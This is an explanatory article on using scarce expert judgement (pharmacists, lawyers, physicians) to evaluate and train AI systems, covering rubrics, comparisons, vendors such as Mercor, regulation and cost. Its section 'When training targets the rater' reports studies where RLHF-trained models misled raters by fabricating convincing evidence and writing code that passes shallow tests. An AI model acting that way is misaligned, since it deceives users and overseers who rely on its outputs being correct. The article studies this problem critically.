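# Turning scarce expert judgement into tests and training signals for AI

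## Why qualified judgement runs short

Judging work in medicine, law, finance and other specialised fields takes an expert, meaning someone qualified to do so by training and often a licence. Hospitals, law firms and banks now give part of the work in these fields to AI systems, mostly large language models, which are programs that write text after training on very large collections of it. Experts have to check whether the output is right, and developers who want to improve a system need their judgements in a form that a training program can use. But nearly all experts already have jobs, and there are few of them compared with the amount of text a model can produce in an afternoon.

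The running example is an invented hospital group whose AI assistant answers staff questions about medication for transplant patients. The group has a log of 2,000 answers, and three transplant pharmacists can give 60 hours between them. The group wants to know how good the answers are and to improve them if possible. A typical question concerns a patient on tacrolimus, a drug that keeps the immune system from rejecting the new organ, who now needs an antifungal that raises the level of tacrolimus in the blood. To judge the answer, a pharmacist has to check the dose change and the date of the next blood test, then consider what the answer left out. Reading the whole log in 60 hours would leave 1.8 minutes per answer. If a careful reading takes ten minutes, which is a guess, the pharmacists can do 360 readings, or cover 180 answers (9% of the log) if two of them read each one.

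### How a judgement enters an AI system

A label is one recorded expert judgement on one item, such as a score, a mark of "unsafe" or a corrected dose. Labels can be used as an evaluation signal, which measures how good a system's output is and helps people make decisions such as whether to withdraw the system from the children's wards. They can also be used as a training signal, or reward, which is a number that an output receives during training. Training changes the model to increase that number. Mistakes tend to do more harm in a reward than in an evaluation. If the pharmacists overlook missing blood tests when they score the output, an evaluation based on their scores will overrate the assistant, but training on those scores can make the assistant stop mentioning blood tests.

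Experts can give their judgement in several forms. In a comparison, an expert such as a pharmacist picks the better of two answers to the same question. A criterion is one checkable statement about what a good or bad answer contains or does, for example "says when to measure the tacrolimus level again". A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, with negative weights for dangerous content. An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the method, add that evaluators should be able to check each criterion independently and reproducibly, which a single overall grade doesn't allow.

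AI models produce far more outputs than experts can label, so developers build substitutes for the expert. An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares answers, usually using a rubric or a reference answer. Developers train a reward model on comparisons or scores to predict how highly people would rate an answer. It learns the standard from these examples, without written instructions.

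Reinforcement learning is the training method that uses such a number. The model produces answers, each answer receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. When the reward comes from people's ratings, normally through a reward model, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three easily confused quantities: what developers truly want, such as correctness; the rating an individual person gives under time pressure; and the cheap automatic score that imitates those ratings during training. Measuring the first typically takes several experts working without a time limit, which Wen and colleagues consider too expensive for large-scale training or evaluation. Most practical systems therefore train on the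 automatic score.

### Where the scarcity comes from

The most obvious cause is that there are too few experts. Transplant pharmacy is a small specialty, and a hospital with three transplant pharmacists can't get a fourth by next month, whatever its budget. Experts' time is also expensive, and in a hospital it is taken from patient care. HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, is one of the largest efforts to use expert judgement. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, or about 185 per physician and ten per conversation. They call this approach prohibitively expensive and see that as the main reason to have language models write the criteria instead.

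Experts also need time to read the material, even when the judgement itself is quick. Wen and colleagues used a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and settling the correct answer to each question took three to five people with no time limit. Those passages were ordinary prose. A patient's record or a loan agreement can be much longer, and the sentence that decides the matter may be anywhere in it.

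Experts also rely on tacit knowledge, which they can apply but cannot readily put into words. A pharmacist may sense that an answer is wrong for a particular patient well before she can point to the line that makes it wrong. This limits how much expert time can be saved by having experts write down their rules once for less expensive workers or machines to apply. Experts still have to apply whatever stays unwritten to each new item themselves.

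Regulated fields add obstacles that money only partly removes. The law reserves some decisions for licence holders, so a well-informed outsider can't make them. Professionals who approve an answer may be held responsible if a patient is harmed, so they may be slow to sign or may decline. Confidentiality further limits who can do the work. The hospital's log contains details of real patients, so an available specialist in another city can't simply open it. The hospital can remove identifying details first, but if it removes too much, it may also lose the kidney function value needed to choose the right dose.

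### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI, and the judgement of qualified people could be part of the evidence. It issued a discussion paper for comment on 18 August 2026 (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the evaluation would be modelled on the way clinicians earn their credentials, because nobody can test every input that such a device might meet. Developers would begin with benchmarks of clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication. They would then gather evidence from real or realistic clinical conditions, with options ranging from a retrospective check on real patient data, through adjudication by clinicians, to a full prospective study. The FDA's paper is not binding, and it states that it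 is neither draft nor final guidance.

According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA is considering whether tools for patients carry more risk, because patients may be less able to assess how reliable an output is. It raises a similar question about tools that generalists use in place of specialists. If so, the hospital's assistant could be riskier when a junior ward doctor uses it than when a transplant pharmacist does.

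FDA has yet to finalise its guidance on what manufacturers should document about AI devices, including performance validation. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a nonbinding draft, and FDA's guidance agenda puts the final version on its B-list, the lower-priority group. In January 2026, FDA moved towards lighter oversight of software that supports clinical decisions. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, a law firm commentary, describes relaxed oversight for tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can independently review. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* warns that makers of products built on language models need to ensure that a health professional can actually complete such a review. The lighter regime therefore relies on the same scarce experts to read the output, with enough time and information to disagree.

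European law has a more direct rule. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It doesn't specify a profession or a number of hours. The duty will also apply later than planned, because an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws in Annex I. Medical-device law is one of those safety laws, so the later date probably applies to the hospital's supplier.

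### Why ordinary raters are a poor substitute

When experts are scarce, a larger number of people without the qualification may not be able to replace them. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated several chatbots' answers to questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the models on accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. The laypeople liked all the models about equally, so their ratings were no use for choosing between them. For ChatGPT, answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand, while for Gemini, lay trust rose with physician-rated accuracy. These correlations deserve little weight because there were only fifteen raters.

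Laypeople's judgements can differ from experts' even when the subject is everyday human contact. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared the scores that crowd workers and trained experts gave the same conversations on 21 components of empathy. Their agreement had a median weighted kappa of 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement, and near misses get partial credit. The crowd gave higher scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 components.

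That upward bias is more troublesome than noise. Ordinary ratings are noisy too. In the dataset behind *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), identical content received ratings across the entire scale. Averaging over more raters reduces this noise, but it doesn't reduce a bias that the raters share. If a hundred people all miss the same drug interaction, their average score will be stable but wrong.

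Laypeople probably respond to how an answer reads, which in law has little to do with whether it is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), every model's answers stayed on topic, with relevancy scores between 0.73 and 0.82. But the correlation between relevancy and correctness was almost zero (0.08) across individual answers and negative (−0.46) across models. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the Polish exam for a public-procurement appeals board. All the models scored zero for their use of legal provisions, and the paper warned that such texts can give non-experts a false sense of legal correctness. Newer models may well score better. Neither result comes from lay readers, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that answers like these would fool the public.

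Using an AI judge instead of a layperson doesn't solve the problem either. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), a judge model reached substantial agreement with medical experts (kappa 0.649). When they disagreed, the experts tended to focus on clinically or linguistically relevant errors, while the judge relied more on surface overlap with the reference answer.

### When training targets the rater

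A poor rater produces a poor measurement, and training makes things worse if it teaches the model to produce whatever that rater mistakes for quality. In 2024, Wen and colleagues set out to show this happening with real people. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote short programs. They trained small models of about seven billion parameters with RLHF, then had people judge outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the reading task, they hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork and gave them three minutes per item. For the programming task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it and write their own tests.

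| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model specific to the task | +6.0% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from general chat preferences | +9.4% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

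Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Raters spent slightly longer on the programs after the models were trained than before (558 seconds against 540) and wrote a few more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence, kept their arguments consistent, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests a person would think of. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

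Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these numbers and concluded, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, that major bugs may explain much of the result. According to their longer write-up, the code cut the stories to 482 tokens during training on the reading task, so for most questions the model never saw the passage it needed. The reward models didn't see the story either. When they reran the original setup, the model ended up choosing the same answer letter about 98% of the time and arguing for it. They then supplied the full text, switched to a newer model with room for it, and had the model reason step by step. After these changes, accuracy rose along with the reward when they used the general reward model.

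The correction is partial, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human raters. When they put the truncation back into their new setup, accuracy fell a lot, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the change of model or prompting must account for some of the difference. Wen's team replied that truncation is common in RL software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source.

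The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. There is better support for the narrower finding that when the reward model had no access to the evidence, training favoured arguments that sounded right, and hurried people accepted more of the wrong ones. A non-specialist who rates advice on tacrolimus is in much the same position as that reward model, because they can read the answer but lack the facts needed to tell whether it is right.

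Later work on the same worry uses different measures. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses got a perfect evaluator rating after RLHF, a 48% increase on the baseline. On the Marketplace benchmark, four kinds of misleading language also became more frequent, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading with statements that are literally true). Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has already happened in production systems tuned on user feedback. They question how large the effect is in standard training on paid raters' judgements.

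### The older bottleneck

AI developers have run short of experts before. From the mid-1960s, Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford built expert systems, programs that reasoned from a store of if–then rules. MYCIN, for example, diagnosed infectious diseases. Companies widely adopted the approach in the 1980s. Every rule had to come from a specialist, so a knowledge engineer would interview the specialist, watch them work through cases, have them sort cards or compare examples, and turn the results into rules. But specialists were in constant demand elsewhere, and much of what they knew did not translate into rules. The field called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, and it became a research subject. It is the most commonly cited disadvantage of expert systems in the literature, though they also fell out of favour because they were slow and hard to connect to a company's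 other software.

A language model already holds much of a field's written knowledge, so pharmacists no longer need to spell out that certain antifungals raise tacrolimus levels. They can concentrate on cases where the model applies the textbook badly. They can also reject an answer without being able to state the rule it broke, which captures some of their tacit knowledge. But an expert who writes a rubric must again put her standards into explicit statements, and each may apply to few cases. An Australian expert system of the 1980s used 661 rules to comment on hospital hormone tests every day, while HealthBench's 48,562 criteria cover 5,000 conversations. Errors have also become harder to trace. When an expert system reached a wrong conclusion, the specialist could follow the chain of rules back to the faulty one and fix it. A language model asked for its reasons produces more text, which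 the pharmacist also has to judge.

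## Finding, vetting and paying experts

The hospital group already employs its three transplant pharmacists. A developer without such staff, or a hospital that wants an outside opinion, has to find experts elsewhere. Where the experts come from affects what they can judge and who owns the criteria they write.

### Where experts come from

General expert-data companies hire professionals as contractors and sell their work to AI developers. Mercor, which started in 2023 as a recruitment firm for programmers, is one of the largest. Its competitors include Surge AI, Scale AI, Snorkel AI and Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates. These companies can recruit people from many professions at short notice. Their contractors grade answers and write grading criteria. *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor* gives the example of a software engineer who checks code for security flaws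 and then designs a rubric for measuring improvement.

The contract determines who owns that rubric. A customer who commissions criteria will usually want to keep them, but Mercor's website also lists "off-the-shelf data", which suggests that it sells some material to more than one buyer. It's therefore worth settling in writing whether the vendor may reuse anything. A general vendor also can't supply the customer's own records and house rules. Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, concedes this in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, where he argues that professional work depends both on how people do a task in general and on how a specific company does it. Outside recruits know how to do the task in general but not how the customer's company does it.

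Some companies that serve a single profession have their own tasks and expert reviewers. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, compiled BigLaw Bench in 2024. Former lawyers from large US firms wrote its 100 tasks, legal experts wrote a rubric for each, and other legal experts reviewed the rubrics. Thomson Reuters also uses rubrics to test its legal assistant, CoCounsel. A general vendor would struggle to match tasks this close to real practice. But the company owns the criteria and cannot give an independent assessment of its own product. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports that neither company's test is fully public.

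In medicine, hospitals hold much of the comparable material, and an in-house panel can use it. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that work in electronic health records, took its tasks from e-consults, in which a doctor sends a written question to a specialist. A board-certified subspecialist had already answered each one during ordinary care. Eleven clinicians, nine of them in internal medicine, were recruited through Stanford's networks. They checked that the generated instructions and scoring checkpoints matched the original answer, that the reasoning still made clinical sense, and that nothing unsafe had been introduced. They could do this because checking a text against a specialist's judgement takes less specialised knowledge than forming that judgement.

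The hospital group could do something similar with advice its transplant pharmacists have already written in patients' notes. An in-house panel can read confidential records, and the employer will normally own what the panel writes. But colleagues tend to share habits, and they may find it awkward to fail a product their employer has bought.

Projects can also find experts through professional bodies and pro bono schemes, in which professionals work for free. A professional body can confirm that someone holds a licence and pass a request on to members in a rare specialty. Pro bono schemes can reach experts whom few projects could afford, and a substantial part of the lawyers' time in *JudgmentBench* was pro bono. But volunteers decide how much time they give, so neither route suits a project that needs 300 answers graded by the end of the month. It is also less clear who owns the criteria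 when nobody has paid for them, and the simplest solution may be to agree at the start that everyone can use them.

### The market in 2026

On 10 November 2026, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, up from about $10 billion in October 2025 (CNA, 2026). According to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*, Foody claimed more than 100 customers and gross sales of $250 million in the latest month, which he annualised to $3 billion.

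The best evidence on Mercor's finances is The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, whose reporters saw financial documents. The unaudited figures put gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

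Gross revenue includes money that Mercor passes on to its contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting, puts the contractors' share at about two-thirds, which would leave Mercor roughly $205 million of the $614 million. It gives a gross margin of 27% for 2025 and 33% for the second quarter of 2026. These details are second-hand, and the summary wrongly presents the 70% as year-on-year growth.

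Annualised figures need even more care. A source cited in Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) says Mercor's annualised revenue passed $1 billion, or $83.3 million a month, in September 2025. The documents imply revenue of about $361 million for all of 2025. If both were right, Mercor would have earned nearly all of that $361 million in the last four months of the year.

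If one or two laboratories brought the work in-house or cut their spending, Mercor would lose much of its income. According to 茄子, Mercor's fundraising material lists Citi, Ramp and Blue Owl as customers and forecasts that foundation-model companies will provide less than a third of revenue by 2030, but that forecast was made to attract investors. Mercor's current dependence on the laboratories also affects small buyers such as the hospital group, because the best contractors may well go first to the laboratories that place the largest orders.

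Its rivals have grown too, although their figures are just as uncertain. The Information reported in April 2026, citing two people familiar with Handshake's finances, that the company's gross annualised revenue from AI training had reached nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January. Surge AI grew without outside investors and had annual revenue of more than $1 billion by July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, in a deal that valued the whole company at around $29 billion.

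### What experts earn

Mercor claimed in 2025 to pay its contractors $95 an hour on average. The San Francisco Standard's *San Francisco’s youngest billionaires are betting on a new kind of job* (2025) reports rates of up to $200 an hour for a workforce that includes many people with doctorates, law degrees or a Wall Street background. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) valued each task at the occupation's median wage. The averages for its public tasks work out at about $42 an hour. Mercor's average is more than twice that, although the two figures cover different mixes of jobs.

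The estimated value of experts' time can vary widely even within one profession. Yang and colleagues valued lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour when it came through partner law firms and $125 when it came through Snorkel AI. These rates were assumed, not paid. Using them, they valued their annotations at about $48,500, while Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), an announcement of the same dataset, gives a figure of $242,000. This fivefold gap suggests that such estimates are too unreliable to use for budgeting.

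At Mercor's published rates, the hospital's 60 hours would cost between $5,700 and $12,000, and at $1,000 an hour, $60,000. The averages mix physicians with programmers, so they are a poor guide to a fair fee for a transplant pharmacist. The cost of covering her shift is probably a better starting point. Paying by the hour also removes an incentive to rush, since someone paid a fixed fee per answer can double her hourly rate by reading twice as fast.

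Many contractors dislike the terms of this work. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, a hostile account that draws on *New York Magazine*, describes very long shifts, contracts that end without warning, and experts who don't know whose model they are training. Keeping experts uninformed is also a problem for the customer, because a pharmacist who doesn't know whether junior doctors or specialists will read an answer can't judge how much a missing warning matters.

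Another objection is that experts are training their own replacements. Foody told The San Francisco Standard that Mercor is building "arguably the largest new category of work", and that people will spend the next decade teaching machines the judgement and taste that only humans have. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and his company's forecasts imply that contractors will get a smaller share of revenue. According to 茄子, Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 56% by 2030, which would leave at most 44% of revenue for contractors and other direct costs. Contractors alone now get about two-thirds. Their total pay could still rise if revenue grows fast enough. But the objection is about jobs in fields such as law and pharmacy, and neither the forecast nor Foody's optimism shows what will happen to those. An employer can at least tell its experts whether their labels will be used to check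 the system, train it or both, and let them refuse.

### Choosing and testing the people

The first step is to choose experts by the judgement the project needs. To decide whether a tacrolimus dose is safe alongside an antifungal, the hospital needs someone who currently manages patients taking both drugs. A general pharmacist could check that an answer agrees with the local protocol, and a ward nurse can judge better than either whether it is clear enough to follow at three in the morning. Splitting the work this way reserves the scarcest experts for the questions only they can answer.

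A narrow definition also shows how few candidates there are. Foody claims that Mercor's network has more than five million experts, but Forbes wrote in April 2026 that the company had recruited 50,000. The larger figure probably includes people who have signed up without doing much work, and neither figure shows how many manage transplant drugs. Even OpenAI required at least five qualified professionals per occupation for *GDPval*, and an occupation is far broader than a specialty. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor how many people meet the exact definition and are free that month. The vendor may reply that it recruits to order, which is reasonable if the buyer sees the recruits' qualifications before work starts.

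Next, someone has to verify the qualification, preferably by checking the licence in the public register, since candidates can forge certificates. For *GDPval*, OpenAI required at least four years in the occupation and a record of recognition or promotion. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants went on to write tasks for the full set, and the average expert had 14 years of experience. Mercor has automated part of this process with an AI interviewer that conducts a structured 20-minute video assessment, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm.

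Vetting can also fail at the vendor. Former Mercor employees told Forbes that the manager of its Anthropic account had recruited his father and brother as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Mercor says it recovered the money and customers lost nothing. Forbes' sources also said staff suspected North Korean operatives of using stolen credentials to get past identity checks. These are former employees' accounts, but they are a good reason for customers to run their own test.

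The usual test is a set of cases with known answers. For the hospital, these could be patients whose later blood tests showed the right answer, or sound answers in which a colleague has planted an error, such as a tacrolimus dose left unchanged. If candidates read 12 cases and need ten right to pass, someone who judges 90% of such cases correctly has an 89% chance of passing, and someone who judges 70% correctly has a 25% chance. Doubling the test to 24 cases, with a pass mark of 20, cuts the weaker candidate's chance to 11%. But at ten minutes a case, testing three people then takes 12 of the 60 hours instead of six. The shorter test is enough for three known colleagues, because it is good at catching impostors, though poor at separating adequate experts from excellent ones.

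Before their judgements count, experts train on a few worked cases, where they can ask what the scores mean and how much detail to write. *GDPval* also used its early work to find supervisors. OpenAI's researchers first reviewed every task themselves, then trained the people who consistently wrote good ones as reviewers, and later made the most skilled of these lead reviewers. Each task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average, while the researchers kept checking samples of what reviewers had approved. Promoting people this way risks producing reviewers who share the researchers' taste.

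Even good experts get tired. In *GDPval*, each comparison of finished pieces of work took over an hour on average, so an expert could make perhaps seven in a full day. The hospital could split each pharmacist's 20 hours into ten sessions and slip in ten answers that she has already judged. These repeats would take five hours in total across the three pharmacists. If a pharmacist contradicts her earlier verdicts mostly towards the end of sessions, or starts spending less time reading records of the same length, the sessions are probably too long.

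An expert can also paste the question into a chatbot and submit the reply. The hospital would then be paying for one model's assessment of another, and the labels would not reveal blind spots the two models share. Signs include comments that would fit any patient, and the same unusual phrasing from experts who have never met. The hospital can get stronger evidence by planting cases that popular chatbots get wrong. If an expert makes the chatbot's mistake on several of them, the hospital should call her and ask her to explain a recent label. A five-minute call costs less than software that monitors her screen, and it leaves no recordings to protect.

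### Confidentiality and the Mercor breach

In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software tool that many companies use to connect their applications to AI models. Mercor confirmed that it was among the companies affected and that outside investigators were investigating, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). A second group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, and Mercor didn't answer Nolan's questions about that claim.

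According to court filings and the hackers' statements, as summarised by The Next Web (2026), the stolen data included 939 gigabytes of source code and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. The names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors and customers may have been exposed. If these figures are right, most of the stolen data was material Mercor had collected to vet people.

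By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the company monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients, used recorded interviews to train AI models, and trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. Contractors on Meta projects reportedly couldn't log hours during the pause, and GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor* says those on at least one project heard only that the project's scope was under review. Meta had still not returned in July, according to 茄子. The wider commercial damage looks small. Mercor's annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June, by the same account, and the November funding round doubled its valuation.

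The breach shows why customers should send a vendor as little data as possible. The hospital could give outside experts invented patients for testing and training, and keep real records on its own computers, where approved reviewers log in to read them. It should also ask how long the vendor keeps interview recordings and screenshots. Test questions need protection too, because if they leak and a developer trains on them, the scores will rise whether or not the assistant has improved. The hospital should therefore keep at least the held-out labels, which are reserved for the final check, on its own computers.

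### Conflicts of interest and closed tests

Before work begins, each expert should declare whether she helped to build the system, has a stake in its supplier or a rival, or wrote any of the answers under review. Hiding the source of each answer helps limit bias from interests she doesn't declare, but she may still guess the source. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from files, yet they admit that graders may have recognised some models, because OpenAI's outputs often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

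Vendors that sell both training data and tests also have a conflict of interest, because they know what kind of data would raise a model's score and profit from selling it. Mercor sells both, and Foody describes custom tests whose results help to show where further training could improve a model. A defender could argue that both jobs need the same rare people, and that an interested party can still report unflattering results. *GDPval* is some evidence for the second point, because OpenAI ran the test and its graders ranked a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.1, first. But that paper was published and open to criticism, and a private report to a customer gets no such scrutiny. It is safer to buy training data from one company and have different people write and grade the final test.

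Ownership can create conflicts too. Meta now owns nearly half of Scale AI, which has served Meta's competitors OpenAI and Google. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds copies of business software for AI agents to practise in. Dina (2026) notes in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Foody had personally invested in Deeptune. A customer should ask who owns a vendor before showing it any unreleased work.

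Outsiders can't tell whether a private test's criteria are sensible or its grading fair. Companies have a fair reason for secrecy, since developers may train on anything public. Releasing part of the test is a workable compromise. OpenAI published 220 of *GDPval*'s 1,320 tasks, and 30 of BigLaw Bench's 100 are now public through *JudgmentBench*. Other experts can then challenge the criteria in the public part, but they must still trust that the hidden tasks are of the same quality. When a vendor offers the hospital a private test of medication advice, the group can ask to see 20 items with their criteria and have a pharmacist score them before she sees the official marks. At ten minutes an item, that takes a little over three hours.

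## Choosing what to ask: scores, comparisons, edits or examples

Once the three pharmacists have passed their entry test, the hospital group has to decide what to ask them to do with each answer. Suppose the assistant sensibly cuts a patient's tacrolimus dose but schedules the next blood test a week too late. A pharmacist could fail the answer, give it three out of five, check it against a list of criteria, compare it with another answer, explain the mistake, correct the date, or write her own answer. She draws on the same knowledge each time, but some of these tasks take much longer than others, and the hospital group can use the results in different ways.

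### Seven forms of judgement

A pass or fail takes a second to record once the pharmacist has done the reading. The results give the hospital a failure rate, which helps it decide whether to withdraw the assistant, and each result can also serve as a reward in training. But a late blood test and a fatal dose both count as one failure, so the hospital can't tell how serious the failures are.

A graded score, such as a mark from one to five, also records severity and takes little extra effort. The hospital can average the marks, follow them over time or train a reward model on them, provided the pharmacists agree on what a three means. Very fine grades may not be useful. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collected physicians' ratings of medical answers on a five-point scale but merged them into three grades, because the distinction between "agree" and "partially agree" added variation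 but no useful information.

The pharmacist gives a rubric score by checking each criterion in turn. This takes longer, and someone has to write the criteria first. But the hospital learns which criteria an answer missed, and it can use the same rubric on the next version of the assistant or give it to an AI judge.

To compare answers, the pharmacist has to read two of them, but she can use her tacit knowledge, and nobody has to define quality or agree on a scale. Developers can use comparisons to rank versions of a system or train a reward model. Comparisons don't show why she preferred one answer, or whether either answer was safe.

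A critique takes a few minutes to write, on top of the reading time. It can describe faults that nobody thought to list in advance, so it is useful for writing new criteria or an AI judge's instructions. But someone has to sort critiques before they can be counted. Patwardhan and colleagues asked their graders for both a ranking and a detailed justification.

An expert can correct a draft quickly if it is nearly right, but correcting a poor one can take longer than starting again. The corrections show exactly where the draft was wrong. The corrected text can serve as a training example, and the two versions together as a comparison. But a busy expert will probably leave anything tolerable unchanged, so the result may be worse than what she would have written herself.

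Writing a worked example from scratch usually takes longest, but the example can capture habits that the pharmacist couldn't put into words. It can serve as a reference answer or something for the AI to imitate, but it doesn't show how far another answer could differ and still be acceptable. The hospital may already have hundreds of worked examples in its patients' notes.

A team that needs comparisons should collect them directly, rather than collecting scores and treating the higher of two as the winner. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that scores given to two responses side by side were inconsistent with scores given to each response alone for 58% of 500 pairs. This is probably because raters notice different things when they can see a second response.

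### How comparisons become a scale

Schools have used comparisons to mark essays. As *Comparative judgement in education research* describes the method, several assessors look at pairs of texts and decide which is the better writing, and a statistical model turns their many decisions into one score per text. The usual model is Bradley–Terry, from 1952. It assumes that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

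P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here a and b are the scores of A and B, and e is about 2.718. Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. To fit the model, a program searches for the scores that make the recorded decisions most probable.

Suppose the hospital has three versions of its assistant, A, B and C. The pharmacists prefer A's answer to B's in 30 of 40 comparisons, and B's to C's in 24 of 40. A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, so A's score is higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. B beats C at odds of 1.5 to 1, so B's score is 0.41 higher than C's. If C's score is zero, B's is about 0.4 and A's about 1.5. The model predicts that A would beat C at odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time, although nobody has compared the two.

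This saves expert time, but it assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. If the pharmacists did compare A with C and A won only half the time, that assumption would probably be wrong. C might be better on drug interactions and worse on everything else. The scores also have no fixed zero, since adding ten to all of them changes none of the predictions. So the hospital could learn that A is the best of the three versions without learning that all three give dangerous advice.

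Placing many items on a scale takes a lot of comparisons. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025), an analysis of 101 datasets, recommends ten comparisons per item.

### A direct test with lawyers

The best direct evidence on rubrics versus comparisons is *JudgmentBench*, which Yang and colleagues released in May 2026. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, 16 on transactions and 14 on litigation, and had Claude Opus 4.6 answer each at three levels of quality. For the top level, they asked for "excellent" analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance, and for the other two, "good" or "intermediate" on all six. This gave the answers an intended order that didn't depend on either rubrics or comparisons.

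Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience took part. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the task's rubric or compared every pair, with no ties allowed. Each lawyer alternated between the two methods from task to task. Together the lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
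| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of pairs in which the higher level won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means that two orders match, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one reverses the other. Guessing would give a win rate of 50%, and two equal rubric scores count as half a win.

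The gap in rank correlation looks much larger than the gap in win rate, though both come from the same judgements, because Yang and colleagues pooled all the judgements on a task before calculating the correlation. Pooling amplifies even a slight tendency to be right. Each pair of levels had 11 to 23 comparisons per task. If 17 lawyers judge independently and each is right 66.9% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right only about 64% of the time, so a gap of 13 points grows to 29. The correlation widens the gap further because it runs from −1 to 1, and with only three levels, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

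Pooling scores can't correct an error they all share. If none of the rubric's criteria covers what makes the excellent answer better, adding more lawyers who use the same rubric won't fix this. The pooled rubric scores ranked the excellent answer above the intermediate one in 57% of tasks, compared with 97% for the pooled comparisons.

The hospital has three pharmacists, not 17. Taking their majority vote would raise 66.9% to 74% and 54.2% to 56%, so the win rates are a better guide than the correlations to what the hospital can expect.

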